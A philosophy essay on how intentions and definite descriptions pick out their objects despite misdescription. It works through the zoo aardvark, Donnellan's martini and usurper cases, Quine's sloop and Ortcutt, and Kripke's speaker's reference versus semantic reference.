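# Intending One Thing While Misdescribing It: Reference, Error and the Attribution of Goals

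## What an intention is about, and two ways of fixing it

Philosophers of language and mind have long asked what connects a thought, wish or intention to the thing it is about. The question is hardest when the thinker is wrong about that thing. Suppose a zoo visitor looks at an aardvark in the corner of an enclosure and says, "The pig in the corner is new to the zoo." Kürbis (2026) uses this example in *Definite Descriptions* to show that a speaker can pick out an animal, and say something true of it, with words that do not fit it. "The pig in the corner" is a misdescription, meaning a description that an agent uses or believes and that is false of the thing the agent has in mind.

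In an extended version of Kürbis's example, a real pig is asleep under the straw in the same corner, where the visitor cannot see it. The visitor decides to come back tomorrow and photograph the pig in the corner. Which animal does the visitor intend to photograph?

Most people will say the intention is about the aardvark. Yet the visitor's description fits the pig, and the visitor would give the same description if asked about the plan. If most people are right, something other than the fit of the words makes the intention about the aardvark, and it is not obvious what. People usually start from an agent's own account to work out what the agent is trying to do, but here that account is wrong, even though it is sincere.

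### Three things that can come apart

Normally, the thing a person has in mind fits both their words and their beliefs about it. In the zoo case, the visitor has the aardvark in mind and believes it is a pig, but the words fit the hidden pig. A referential intention is an intention to speak or think about a particular thing. The visitor seems to have one whose object is the aardvark, even though the words and the belief are false of it.

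Unlike the zoo visitor, the speaker in an example from Donnellan's (1966) *Reference and Definite Descriptions* does not believe the description he uses. He firmly believes that the man on the throne is a usurper. Wishing to see him, he asks the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" The speaker has the man on the throne in mind and has no false belief about him, but the words would fit the rightful king, if there is one living in exile. Donnellan adds that the followers may not think the man is king either, and that each side may know what the other thinks, yet the question can still be about the right man. So a description can pick out the right person even when nobody in the conversation believes it. Honest mistakes like the zoo visitor's are more common, but the usurper example is a reason to distinguish an agent's words from the agent's beliefs when asking what fixes the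 object of an intention.

### What fits the words: Russell and Strawson

The thing that fits the words has the most exact theory of the three. "The pig in the corner" is a definite description, a phrase of the form "the F". In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) started from such descriptions that fit nothing. He observed that "The present King of France is bald" is plainly false, and therefore not nonsense, even though France has no king for it to be about. The meaning of the sentence therefore cannot depend on the phrase standing for someone.

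Russell's solution was to take the phrase apart. "The father of Charles II was executed" means that someone begat Charles II, that nobody else did, and that this person was executed. In general, "The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F, and it is G. In symbols:

∃x (Fx & ∀y (Fy → x = y) & Gx)

This means that there is an x that is F, anything that is F is identical with that x, and x is G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) splits the formula into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. If any of these claims is false, the whole sentence is false. The phrase "the F" does not appear in the formula, and no part of the formula stands for a particular man or animal, which is why the sentence can have a meaning when there is no such man or animal.

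Russell could still define a link between the phrase and a thing. A definite description denotes the one thing that fits it, if there is exactly one. "The author of *Waverley*" denotes Walter Scott because Scott alone wrote the novel.

A speaker can denote someone without having that person in mind. Donnellan imagines someone in 1960 who studies the mood of Republican leaders and predicts, "The Republican candidate for president in 1964 will be a conservative." The description denotes Barry Goldwater, who went on to win the nomination. Donnellan thinks it would be wrong to say that the speaker had talked about Goldwater, when the speaker had no idea he would run. If denoting were the same as referring, people could refer to someone without knowing it. Donnellan's view seems right, so we can use Russell's definition to identify the thing that fits a description, but not to determine whether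 the speaker had that thing, another thing or nothing in particular in mind.

P. F. Strawson replied to Russell in 1950 that speakers, rather than expressions, refer, and that a speaker who uses "the F" presupposes rather than asserts that there is exactly one F. As Kürbis explains the view, if there is no F, the speaker has nothing to refer to, and the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise.

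If the enclosure holds no pig, the visitor's remark is false on Russell's view and neither true nor false on Strawson's. If it holds one pig, hidden under the straw, Russell's analysis makes the truth of the remark depend on how long that pig has lived at the zoo. In both cases, the aardvark has no bearing on whether the remark is true. Donnellan accounted for the visitor's reference to the aardvark by distinguishing referential from attributive uses of descriptions, and Saul Kripke did so by distinguishing what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to.

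### Wanting a sloop

Russell also noticed that a description inside a report of someone's state of mind can be read in two ways. King George IV, the story went, wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Normally this means that the king wanted to know whether a single person wrote the novel and that person was Scott. But it can also mean that a single person did write the novel, and the king wanted to know, of that particular man, whether he was Scott. Russell remarks that this would be true if the king had seen Scott at a distance and asked, "Is that Scott?" The king need never have heard of the novel, because the person reporting his wish supplies the description.

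Wanting has the same double reading. The standard example comes from W. V. Quine. Someone says, "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat with one mast. The speaker may have a certain boat in view. Or the speaker may want what Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, calls "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine first writes the two readings like this:

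- A particular sloop: ∃x (x is a sloop & I wish that I have x)
- Just any sloop: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop & I have x)

Quine called the readings relational and notional, but they are commonly called de re ("of the thing") and de dicto ("of what is said"). An attitude is de re if it concerns a particular thing, however described, and de dicto if the description is part of what the agent believes or wants. Someone can have a de dicto attitude even if nothing fits the description, so a person can hunt unicorns although none exist.

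Quine then corrects the de re formula, for a reason that bears on misdescription. A man called Ralph has several times glimpsed someone in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances, and takes him for a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired pillar of the community at the beach, and would sincerely deny that he is a spy. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy under one description but not under the other, so it is unclear what "Ralph believes that x is a spy" could mean when x is simply the man. Quine therefore treats the de re belief as a relation among Ralph, the property of being a spy, and Ortcutt. Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, whatever anyone calls him. The corrected de re desire likewise relates a person, the property of being something that person has, and a boat.

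By the same reasoning, Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, and Quine accepts this unwelcome consequence of the remedy. He denies that it amounts to charging Ralph with contradiction, because it does not follow that Ralph believes of anyone that he both is and is not a spy. A person can therefore have opposed attitudes to one thing without any failure of logic, if they do not recognise it as one thing.

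Quine held that the sloop sentence is ambiguous because "want" has two senses, but others attribute the ambiguity only to the position of the words "there is an x". Cohen (2008) points out in lecture notes on Quine's paper that the formulas, as written above, seem to differ only in that position. The dispute matters little here, since both sides agree that the readings differ and that both occur.

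### What would fulfil the desire

A practical way to tell the readings apart is to ask what would count as success. The satisfaction condition of a desire, an order or an intention is what would have to happen to fulfil it. This idea is central to the philosopher John Searle's account of the mind. According to *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle, a belief is satisfied when it is true, a desire when it is fulfilled, and an intention when the agent carries it out.

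Two people can both say "I want a sloop" and have desires that different events would fulfil. Suppose one wants the *Marianne*, a sloop lying in the harbour (a de re desire), and the other wants any sloop at all (a de dicto desire). If each inherits some other sloop, only the second person gets what they wanted. If the *Marianne* burns, the first person's desire can no longer be fulfilled, but the second person's is as easy to fulfil as before.

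If the *Marianne* is really a cutter, a similar boat with one mast and more sails at the front, the person who wants her may mistake her for a sloop. Getting her would still fulfil the desire for that boat, though it would not satisfy someone who wanted just any sloop. Quine's de re formula is now false as written, because "x is a sloop" stands outside the wish and has to be true of the boat. But the person still has the desire, and a better-informed reporter only needs to replace "x is a sloop" with "x is a cutter" to report it correctly. The reporter is responsible for a description outside the wish, while a description inside it belongs to the person wishing and determines what would fulfil the wish.

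A real buyer may want the *Marianne* in particular and also want a sloop, and may want the *Marianne* partly because she is supposed to be one. If they learn that she isn't one, they may lose interest. That would show that the belief was among their reasons, but not that they had never wanted that boat.

Intentions differ from desires in a way that matters for saying what an agent is doing. According to *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, a paper critical of Searle's later work, a desire is satisfied by a state of affairs, whereas an intention is satisfied by an action. The uncle's will can fulfil a desire to have a sloop but not an intention to buy one. The zoo visitor's intention is also satisfied by an action, and the two candidates are photographing the aardvark and photographing the pig.

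### Fit or relation

To call the visitor's intention de re is to say that it is about a particular animal, but this does not explain why it is about that animal rather than another. Jessica Pepp frames the general question as one about grounds, asking what makes it the case that someone is thinking about a particular thing. There are two broad answers, which Pepp calls satisfactional and non-satisfactional in *Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism*.

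On the satisfactional answer, an intention is about whatever fits the agent's description. Someone thinks about a thing because it alone meets a condition that the person believes exactly one thing to meet. In Pepp's example, a woman who knows that there is always exactly one cat in her garden at this time of day can believe of today's cat that it is hungry, without having seen it. Similarly, people can wonder about the most recent common ancestor of everyone now alive, and only fit seems able to connect them with that individual. The worry is that this answer makes it too easy to think about things. Anyone who believes that there is a tallest human, a second tallest and so on would thereby be thinking about every one of them.

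On the non-satisfactional answer, an intention is about whatever stands in the right relation to the agent, whether or not the agent's description fits it. The relation may be perception, as with the aardvark, or a longer causal history from an object through someone's memory of it to a present thought. It may also pass through a community, as when a pupil has heard of a dead philosopher only from a teacher who heard of him from others.

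Few philosophers think that one answer covers every case. Even those who explain most thought by fit usually allow exceptions, and Pepp gives a reason. Many of the conditions people rely on are like "the cat in *my* garden". The woman can believe that something meets this condition only if she is already thinking about herself. If she thinks about herself only by way of a further condition, the same question arises about that one, so the series must end in a thought that does not depend on fit. Someone can also have a single thing in mind on both grounds at once. Philosophers disagree about how far each answer extends, and a misdescription is useful because the two answers can then pick out different things.

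In an earlier paper, *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* (2010), Pepp applies the contrast to intentions. Someone sees a rock, takes it for a man, and makes a remark with the intention of referring to "the man I am looking at". A man is also in view, but seeing him did not prompt the remark. If the description in the intention determines what the speaker intends to refer to, it is the man. On what Pepp calls the Process View, the speaker intends to refer to the rock, because the rock played the right role in producing the remark. Pepp compares this with seeing. People see whatever object is at the other end of the visual process, however badly they make it out.

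Defenders of fit can reply that an agent has many beliefs about a thing, and some of them may be true. The zoo visitor also thinks of the aardvark as "the animal I am looking at", which fits it perfectly well and could be the description that determines what the intention is about. Pepp suggests that this gets the order wrong, and that people form their descriptions, good and bad, because they already have the thing in mind. Pepp does not consider the point conclusive, and the relational answer has its own difficulty, which comes from another of Quine's arguments. Whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", so do the rabbit's undetached parts, so causation alone does not determine whether the person means the animal or its parts. Some philosophers conclude that the agent's concepts must settle at least that question.

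A single false description therefore cannot decide between the two answers, because the agent may also have a true one. The idea of fit would face a more serious challenge if every description the agent could offer were false of the thing, or fitted something else better, and the intention still seemed to be about that thing.

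## The man with the martini: referring to someone by a false description

Donnellan's challenge to Russell and Strawson in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* starts from the observation that people use the same description, in the same sentence, for two different purposes. The challenge does not require a speaker whose every description is false.

Suppose someone finds Smith's body. Smith was the most lovable person in the world and was brutally killed, so the finder, who has no idea who did it, exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane." Now suppose that Jones is on trial for the murder, and a spectator who sees him behaving oddly in the dock says the same thing. The finder is speaking of whoever killed Smith, and Donnellan calls this an attributive use of the description. The spectator already has Jones in mind and uses the description referentially, to pick him out. "Jones", or "that man"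 with a nod towards the dock, would have worked just as well.

The difference shows when nothing fits the description. Suppose Smith actually killed himself. Then the finder has called nobody insane and has said nothing true. (Donnellan leaves open whether the remark is false, as Russell would hold, or neither true nor false, as Strawson would.) But the spectator has still called Jones insane. Jones could complain, and the spectator couldn't defend the remark by pointing out that Jones didn't murder Smith. If Jones is insane, the spectator has said something true about him. Even a listener who was already sure of Jones's innocence would have known whom the spectator meant.

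In Donnellan's second pair of cases, two people ask the same question. A guest at a party notices an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" If the glass holds only water, the guest has still asked about a particular man, and someone who knows him can give his name. The chairman of the local Teetotalers Union asks it after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. He has nobody in particular in mind, so if his informant is wrong, there is no person he was asking about, and his question has no straightforward answer.

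*Reference and Misdescriptions* (Marino, 2011) recounts two guessing games that Donnellan later used to illustrate the contrast. In the attributive game, one player gives some descriptions and the others look for an object that fits them. In the referential game, the player first chooses an object and then tries to describe it so that the others can work out what it is. The player can misdescribe the object only in the referential game. Likewise, Donnellan says that the person who finds Smith's body cannot have misdescribed Jones or anyone else, because that person was not speaking of anyone in particular. To misdescribe something, a speaker must have it in mind independently of the description.

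### Why belief does not settle the use

The finder has no view about who killed Smith, whereas the spectator thinks Jones did. But Donnellan gives counterexamples to show that believing that a particular person is the F is neither necessary nor sufficient for using "the F" referentially.

Suppose everyone, including the speaker, is convinced that Jones is guilty. The speaker says that Smith's murderer is insane because anyone who killed poor Smith in that horrible way must be, not because of how Jones behaved in court. If Jones turns out to be innocent and the real murderer is insane, the speaker can still claim to have been right, whether or not Jones is insane. So the speaker used the description attributively, even though they were sure that Jones fitted it.

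In the usurper case, by contrast, the man who asks after "the king" uses the description referentially without believing that it fits. Donnellan concedes that such cases may be parasitic on more ordinary ones. People normally choose a description they believe fits, because a wrong one is likely to mislead the audience. A speaker's beliefs are therefore good evidence of how he is using a description, but on Donnellan's view his intentions on that occasion determine the use.

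An observer who knows only what a speaker said and believes may therefore still not know whom the speaker was talking about. Knowing how the speaker would defend the remark helps. The spectator would cite what Jones is doing in the dock, and the other speaker would cite the state of the body. Sometimes the sentence alone shows which use is intended. Donnellan thinks that "Point out the man who is drinking my martini" probably allows only the attributive use, presumably because the speaker wants help finding the culprit.

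Anyone reporting a referential remark can change the description, as with a de re desire. If someone takes Jones for a woman's husband and says, "Her husband is kind to her", others can report that the speaker called Jones kind, even if the woman has never married.

### How wrong can a description be?

Mistaking water in a martini glass for a martini is an understandable error. To find out how much error is possible before a referential use fails to refer, Donnellan imagines a speaker who seems to see a man walking in the distance and asks, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" He then varies what is really there.

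| What is there | Has the speaker referred to anything? | Does the question have an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a walking stick | Yes, to the man | Yes |
| A man with an umbrella | Yes, to the man | Yes, though a listener may also correct the speaker |
| A rock that looks like a man | Yes, to the rock | Not a straightforward one |
| Nothing at all, perhaps only a trick of the light | Perhaps not | Presumably not |

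The surprising case is the rock. A listener who can see that it is a rock would mislead the speaker by replying, "No, that is not the professor of history", because this suggests that the thing is some other person. Donnellan blames the question, because the speaker has referred to the rock but asked something that makes no sense to ask of a rock.

On this account, reference fails only when there is nothing of which the speaker could say, "That is what I was referring to, though I now see that I was wrong about it." A speaker can refer to something even if the audience picks out the wrong thing or nothing at all, and however many words of the description are false. In the rock example, the whole description is wrong, yet Donnellan thinks that the speaker has referred just as much as someone who mistakes an umbrella for a stick.

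Woodfield (2019), in *On Referring Referentially*, wonders whether "the man carrying a walking stick" can refer to a rock, and ends by proposing a compromise. The speaker must intend to refer to some existing object, and the words must fit that object better than anything else in the context. The phrase can then refer to the rock if nothing else nearby fits it better. But this makes reference depend on things that have no connection with the speaker. In the zoo case, the visitor's phrase "the pig in the corner" would refer to the aardvark. If a keeper then hid a real pig under the straw, and the hidden pig counted as part of the context, the visitor would no longer refer to the aardvark, although nothing about the visitor had changed. Woodfield admits to having no exact definition of context, so it is hard to say whether the pig would count.

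Donnellan's line between the rock and nothing at all is also less clear than it looks. Marino objects that it is very hard to imagine a case where absolutely nothing is present, since even a trick of the light is something. Suppose a patch of shadow made the speaker think there was a man. Why didn't the speaker refer to the shadow, as the other speaker referred to the rock? Perhaps because the speaker meant to ask about a solid object standing over there, which the shadow isn't. If so, the speaker's idea of the target does restrict what the target can be, but loosely enough that someone can refer to a rock while mistaking it for a man.

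### Humpty Dumpty's objection

Alfred MacKay replied to Donnellan in 1968 in *Mr. Donnellan and Humpty Dumpty on Referring*. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument". When Alice objects, he tells her that a word "means just what I choose it to mean". MacKay thought Donnellan had given speakers the same freedom with descriptions.

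As Woodfield explains, MacKay recognised that in Donnellan's examples the description almost fits the man, or the audience shares the speaker's mistake. But Donnellan's theory requires neither. If it is enough that the speaker has a thing in mind and intends to refer to it, then someone looking at a book and a rock could refer to the book as "the rock on the table", and "the square root of 25" could refer to something other than five.

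Donnellan replied in the same year, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Together Again*, that intending is harder than Humpty Dumpty supposes, because intentions are tied to expectations. *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?* (Bianchi and Bonanini, 2014) quotes the reply at length. A normal adult in normal circumstances can flap their arms, but not with the intention of flying, because they do not expect to take off. Similarly, a speaker cannot say "It's cold here", out of the blue, to the next person who comes into the room and mean that it is hot, or say "Please bring me the rock" and refer to a book. The speaker has no reason to expect the newcomer to understand the words that way, and so cannot have the intention.

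The limit depends on the situation, and some situations allow strange descriptions. If two friends have a running joke about an unreadably dense book, one of them might well refer to it as "the rock". Donnellan used the end of his own article as an example. Dožudić (2013), in *Reference in Context*, quotes his remark that if he finished with "There's glory for you", readers might think him arrogant but could not accuse him of being unintelligible, because they had all read about Humpty Dumpty by then.

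The Open University makes a similar reply in its course material on behalf of Paul Grice, who explained speakers' meaning in terms of what they intend their audience to recognise. The reply is that Humpty Dumpty talks of what he chooses, but a person can choose or want something without meeting the conditions for intending it.

Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, thinks that people can intend what they do not expect to achieve. For example, a shipwrecked woman whose only hope is to swim to shore may be too realistic to believe she can make it. She may still quite rationally intend to reach the shore, since she has nothing to lose. Devitt credits the point about desperate situations partly to a footnote in Donnellan's reply. Devitt goes further and suggests that even someone who believes success is impossible can intend it, in the hope that the belief is mistaken.

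Even if the swimmer intends only to try, as a defender of Donnellan could say, Devitt has a weaker principle that also answers the Humpty Dumpty problem. The less people expect to succeed at something, the less likely they are to intend it. People who know English know that strangers will not understand "the rock" as a name for a book, so they will hardly ever try to use it as one. Donnellan says that speakers cannot intend such a use, but the weaker claim that they almost never would is enough to explain why conversation still works.

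Dožudić points out that Donnellan's reply leaves another of MacKay's complaints unanswered. MacKay says that a speaker does not *refer* to a thing with words that do not fit it, even when the audience understands perfectly. The speaker has only made it possible to tell in some other way what he or she is talking about. This is partly a dispute over the word "refer", but Dožudić thinks there is also a real disagreement about whether such uses have anything to do with what the words mean. Kripke later pursued that disagreement with a case in which two people take Smith for Jones.

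But MacKay's complaint relies on the idea that someone can have a thing in mind while misdescribing it. In Woodfield's account, MacKay lists four things that matter to referring: the speaker's intentions, the expression, the audience and "the object of intended reference". The object has to be listed separately from the expression. If the words settled which object the speaker intended, someone who called a book "the rock on the table" would have intended the rock, and there would be nothing to object to.

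### Thinking without an audience

Suppose the party guest silently wonders who the man drinking a martini is. The guest has no audience to have expectations about, so Donnellan's answer to MacKay cannot explain what limits the guest's thoughts.

Saying that thinkers are their own audience would not help much. Woodfield considers this for people who speak while alone, and notes that it would make the requirement of an audience trivial. Devitt objects more generally to explaining meaning by intentions to communicate. People mean something when they make notes, muse aloud and try out lines for a poem. He adds the case of a witty person, bored by small talk, who looks forward to watching the listener miss the point. It is not plausible that each of these people must be thinking about an audience they hope will understand them.

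Even if the limit does not apply to private thought, Humpty Dumpty cannot do entirely as he likes there, according to Joseph Almog, whose view Marino describes. Almog divides referring into two stages. An object first comes to be in someone's mind through a causal connection, such as seeing it, and the person then looks for words to convey it. The audience matters only at the second stage. At the first, the person is constrained by what he or she has come into contact with. The guest can silently call the man with the glass anything, but cannot simply decide to have in mind a stranger in another city whom the guest has never seen or heard of.

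This constraint applies only to thoughts that correspond to the referential use. The guest can still wonder attributively about the tallest person in that other city, whoever that is, just as the chairman can wonder alone who is drinking at his party. So Donnellan's distinction applies to thought as well as speech, although his reply to MacKay applies only to speech.

Marino thinks that Almog makes referring too easy, hardly different from thinking about something. On Marino's view, referring is a social act, and someone who says "the square root of two" to a stranger and means a book has tried to refer and failed. Marino may well be right about referring, but the thought that precedes the failed attempt is still about the book. Otherwise we couldn't say what the speaker had failed to refer to. People can sensibly try to say only what they can expect an audience to grasp, but this limit has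 little bearing on what they can think about or intend to do.

### What it is to have someone in mind

Donnellan relied on the phrase "having in mind" in 1966 without explaining it. Devitt regards the phrase as only a useful starting point, because it doesn't explain why the speaker has one thing in mind rather than another.

Devitt thinks the rival phrase, "intending to refer", is worse. Taken literally, it credits speakers with thoughts about reference, which three-year-olds probably don't have although they refer to things all day. It can also mislead. Suppose the party guest believes that the man with the glass is the host's brother. In an ordinary sense, the guest then intends to refer to the host's brother. But if the brother is really the man by the piano, someone who took this report at face value would conclude that the guest was asking about the man by the piano. Every false belief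 the guest has about the man with the glass can produce another such report. Devitt admits that talk of having someone in mind is vague enough to mislead in the same way.

Devitt's own explanation, in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt, 2025), is that a speaker has a particular object in mind because of a causal link to it, which he calls a grounding. The link forms when the object is the focus of the speaker's perception. A past perception is enough, so the guest can still have the man in mind the next morning. But Devitt also holds that the description must fit the man for the words to designate him, so "the man drinking a martini" does not designate the man with the water, even though the guest's thought is about him.

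A person usually has several things in mind at once. The guest may see the man with the glass, the friend beside him and the host across the room, and so have all three in mind. Bianchi and Bonanini therefore add a condition to their reconstruction of Donnellan's view. The speaker refers to a thing if having *that* thing in mind helps, in the appropriate way, to explain why the speaker used those words then. The guest's question is about the man with the glass because noticing him prompted it. They also allow that a speaker can come to have someone in mind through other people, by hearing or reading about them.

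They quote an example from Almog that shows how little the choice of words matters on this view. A speaker at a party has Sir Alfred in mind and may call him "he", "she" if he is dressed as a woman, "George" if a prankster has supplied the wrong name, or "a tipsy theologian" even if he is not a theologian. The speaker has the same link to Sir Alfred in every case.

Not everyone accepts that words get their objects from thoughts. *Two Ways of Being a (Direct) Referentialist* (Bianchi, 2012) contrasts Donnellan's "psychological model", on which people refer to a thing because they are thinking of it, with a "social model", on which an expression has its reference independently of the speaker's mind. Bianchi has some sympathy with an extreme version of the social model, on which people can think of a thing because they think in words that already refer to it. The silent party guest is an awkward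 case for that version, since the words the guest is thinking fit somebody else or nobody. Its defenders would probably have to say that the guest is also thinking "that man", and then explain how "that" picks out the man without help from the guest's mind.

### Fitting the intention or helping to produce it

The causal accounts of having an object in mind belong with Pepp's Process View, on which the object's part in producing the intention is what matters. In *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination*, Pepp uses the name "Determination View" for the appeal to fit. Donnellan's cases raise difficulties for both views.

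The Determination View can easily handle the usurper. The speaker says "the king", but the content of his intention can be "the man on that throne", which fits. The view handles the martini case almost as easily, because "the man I am looking at" fits the man with the water. But if the speaker is looking at a rock, that description fails too, and the defender of fit has to fall back on something like "the thing I am looking at". Each new mistake requires a thinner description. A speaker who learns about the rock will say at once, "So that's what I was talking about", but it is not obvious that the thinner description was part of his intention all along, since it may just be what remains after he takes back the false parts.

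The last walking-stick case favours fit. If nothing is there, nothing fits "the thing I am looking at", and the Determination View correctly predicts that the speaker has failed to refer. The Process View is harder to defend here, because the trick of the light did help to produce the question. Its defenders must explain why a rock is suitably involved and a shadow is not. They can use Pepp's comparison with seeing and say that the speaker saw the rock in the earlier case, while in this one the light only made it seem that there was something to see. That is plausible, but the view is then only as clear as our understanding of what it is to see one thing rather than another.

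Pepp also makes a suggestion that narrows the gap between the views. Perhaps nobody can think about an object without taking it to be something, such as a man or a dark shape. It would not follow that the object is whatever fits that description. When a person sees a tree, the image on the retina is a step in a process that the tree began. Seeing the tree does not depend on its being the one thing that the image perfectly represents. A description, true or false, might be a similar step in thinking about something.

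The Process View also doesn't require the thinker to be able to identify the thing they are thinking of. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, distinguishes the claim that names refer to things because speakers are thinking of them from the claim that thinking of a thing requires a way of telling which thing it is. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. A week later, the guest might still wonder who the man was, even if unable to pick him out of a line-up.

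By then the guest's other descriptions may also be wrong. Suppose the guest tells a friend about "the tall man who was drinking a martini at Anna's party". The man was of average height, his glass held water, and the party was Ben's. The guest is no longer looking at him, so "the man I am looking at" doesn't fit him either, and if there was a tall man with a martini at Anna's party, the guest's description fits that man instead. A defender of fit can still offer "the man I am remembering", but this fits the man from Ben's party only because the guest's memory comes from him, so it relies on the causal relation it was supposed to replace.

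## Smith taken for Jones: what the speaker means and what the words mean

People can misapply a name just as they can a description, and Saul Kripke built his reply to Donnellan on such a mistake. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (Kripke, 1977), two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones (not the Smith and Jones of the murder trial). One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. In their shared language, "Jones" is a name for Jones and not for Smith. Yet in some sense they are both talking about Smith, and the second person is right about him if Smith is raking the leaves, whatever Jones is doing.

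Nobody would conclude that "Jones" sometimes means Smith. Kripke thinks we should be just as reluctant to conclude that "the man drinking a martini" sometimes stands for a man drinking water.

### Two kinds of reference, two kinds of intention

Kripke borrows Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. Speaks (2005), in *Semantics & pragmatics*, recounts Kripke's example of one burglar telling another, "The cops are around the corner." The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the burglar may mean that it is time to run.

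The same division applies to reference. The semantic referent of an expression is what it stands for by the conventions of the speaker's language. For a name, this is the bearer, and for a description, it is the one thing that fits it. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about on that occasion and believes to be the semantic referent.

The last condition excludes the man who asks about "the king" while believing him to be a usurper. Kripke leaves such cases out for simplicity and compares them to irony. Calling a traitor "a fine friend" does not give the phrase a second meaning, and Kripke sees no more reason to think that "the king" has one.

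Both kinds of reference depend on intentions. A speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for a certain man, which gives the name its semantic referent in that person's speech. On a particular occasion, the speaker also has a specific intention to talk about a certain thing. In what Kripke calls the simple case, the specific intention is just the general one put to use, as when someone who hasn't seen Jones for a month wonders aloud how Jones is. In the complex case, the speaker has a separate specific intention, such as to talk about the man over there, and believes that this man is also the one the general intention is about. Nobody will notice the two intentions if that belief is true, but if it is false, the speaker refers to one man with a word that stands for another.

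Kripke proposes that Donnellan's attributive use of descriptions is the simple case and the referential use is the complex case. The person who finds Smith's body has only the general intention, while the spectator at the trial also has a specific intention to speak of the man in the dock. *Understanding the Intentions Behind the Referential/Attributive Distinction* (2017) finds the proposal inadequate as it stands, and adds that a use is attributive when the general intention is the speaker's only or primary intention.

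### "Her husband is kind to her"

The party guest asked a question, which cannot be true or false, so the dispute about truth has centred on a statement, in an example from Leonard Linsky that Donnellan quotes. Someone mistakes a man for a spinster's husband and says, "Her husband is kind to her". Linsky holds that the speaker may well be referring to that man, but the statement is neither true nor false because it presupposes that she has a husband.

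Donnellan agrees about the reference but objects to talk of "the statement". If the man is kind to her, the speaker has said something true *about him*. Donnellan admits that those who know she is single would not want to say, "It is true that her husband is kind to her." But he thinks this is only because saying so would suggest that they believe the man is her husband. If they shared the speaker's mistake, they would agree in the same words.

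Kripke changes the example by giving the woman a husband who is cruel to her. The kind man whom the speaker has noticed is her lover. The description now fits the husband, who isn't kind, so on Russell's analysis the sentence is false. Kripke can accept that the speaker said something true of the lover, just as the onlooker said something true of Smith, but he sees no reason to add that the English sentence is true.

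Donnellan's explanation of our reluctance is less convincing when the woman has a cruel husband. Saying "It is true that her husband is kind to her" still gives a wrong impression of what the speaker believes, as it does when she is single, but it also misinforms people about her husband, and most of us would give that as our reason for not saying it.

Ramachandran and Rosental (2000) return to the murder trial in *The Ambiguity Thesis vs. Kripke's Defence of Russell* and reach a similar verdict. Suppose that Jones, in the dock, is insane but innocent, and that the real murderer is a sane man called Patel. They judge that a spectator who says "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning Jones, has not said anything literally true. If Jones is sane and Patel insane, they judge that the spectator has said something literally true. So the truth of the words seems to depend on Patel, whom the description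 fits, even though the spectator was right about Jones in the first version and wrong about him in the second.

### A community that speaks Russell's language

Kripke's main argument does not rely on our judgements about which sentences are literally true. It concerns what Donnellan's examples could prove, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Donnellan offers his examples as evidence that Russell's analysis is wrong for English.
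2. Imagine a community whose language is as much like English as possible, except that we stipulate that Russell's analysis of "The F is G" is correct for it.
3. They make the same mistakes as we do. One of them sees a man across the room with a glass of sparkling water, thinks he is the only man there drinking champagne, and says, "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight."
4. The listeners will often realise who prompted the remark. If he is happy, they will feel that the speaker was right about him, even if they know what is in the glass.
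5. So the community would give us the same examples, and the same intuitions about them, as Donnellan found in English.
6. Evidence that we would find even if an analysis were correct cannot refute it. Donnellan's examples therefore do not, by themselves, refute Russell's analysis of English.

Speaks describes three versions of the imaginary language. In the weakest, sentences with "the" have the truth conditions that Russell's theory gives them. In the intermediate version, they also have the same meaning as his longer paraphrases. In the strongest, the language lacks the word "the", so people have to say, "Exactly one man over there is drinking champagne, and he is happy tonight." This last version is the most persuasive because it contains no phrase that could refer to the man with the water. Even so, a speaker might say this because of him, and listeners might follow the speaker's gaze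 and understand whom the speaker means.

Kripke concludes only that mistakes like the one about the martini do not show that Russell's theory fails. He tentatively thinks the theory probably does fail, but because of descriptions such as "the table", which don't contain enough information to single out one thing.

Kripke also imagines a language with two words where English has one. "The" works as Russell says, while "ze" stands for the thing the speaker has in mind. Anyone who thinks the English "the" is ambiguous thinks, in effect, that English has both words, pronounced alike. But people who spoke this language could still use the unambiguous "the" when they had a particular man in mind and wrongly believed that he fitted the description. We would need the idea of speaker's reference to explain what they were doing, and that idea already explains the English cases without a second meaning.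 It also explains mistakes that don't involve "the", such as calling out "Smith" to warn Jones about a car. Kripke calls it "the lazy man's approach to philosophy" to posit an ambiguity whenever a theory runs into trouble.

Donnellan had denied that the sentences were ambiguous in grammar or word meaning, and suggested "pragmatically ambiguous" instead. According to Salmon's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Donnellan confirmed in correspondence in 1993 that he had always thought of descriptions as indexical. An indexical, such as "I", has one meaning but can stand for different things on different occasions. Kripke's complaint about needless meanings does not directly apply to that view, but Salmon thinks one could probably make a similar complaint about needless indexicality.

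### How often people do it

Marga Reimer, whose objection Ramachandran and Rosental discuss, points out that people use descriptions referentially all the time. People don't normally use "somebody" this way, although a parent who looks hard at one child and says, "Somebody has been at the biscuits", is talking about that child. In the imaginary community, "the F" is a phrase of the same general type as "somebody", so it is unclear why people there would use it for particular individuals as routinely as we do.

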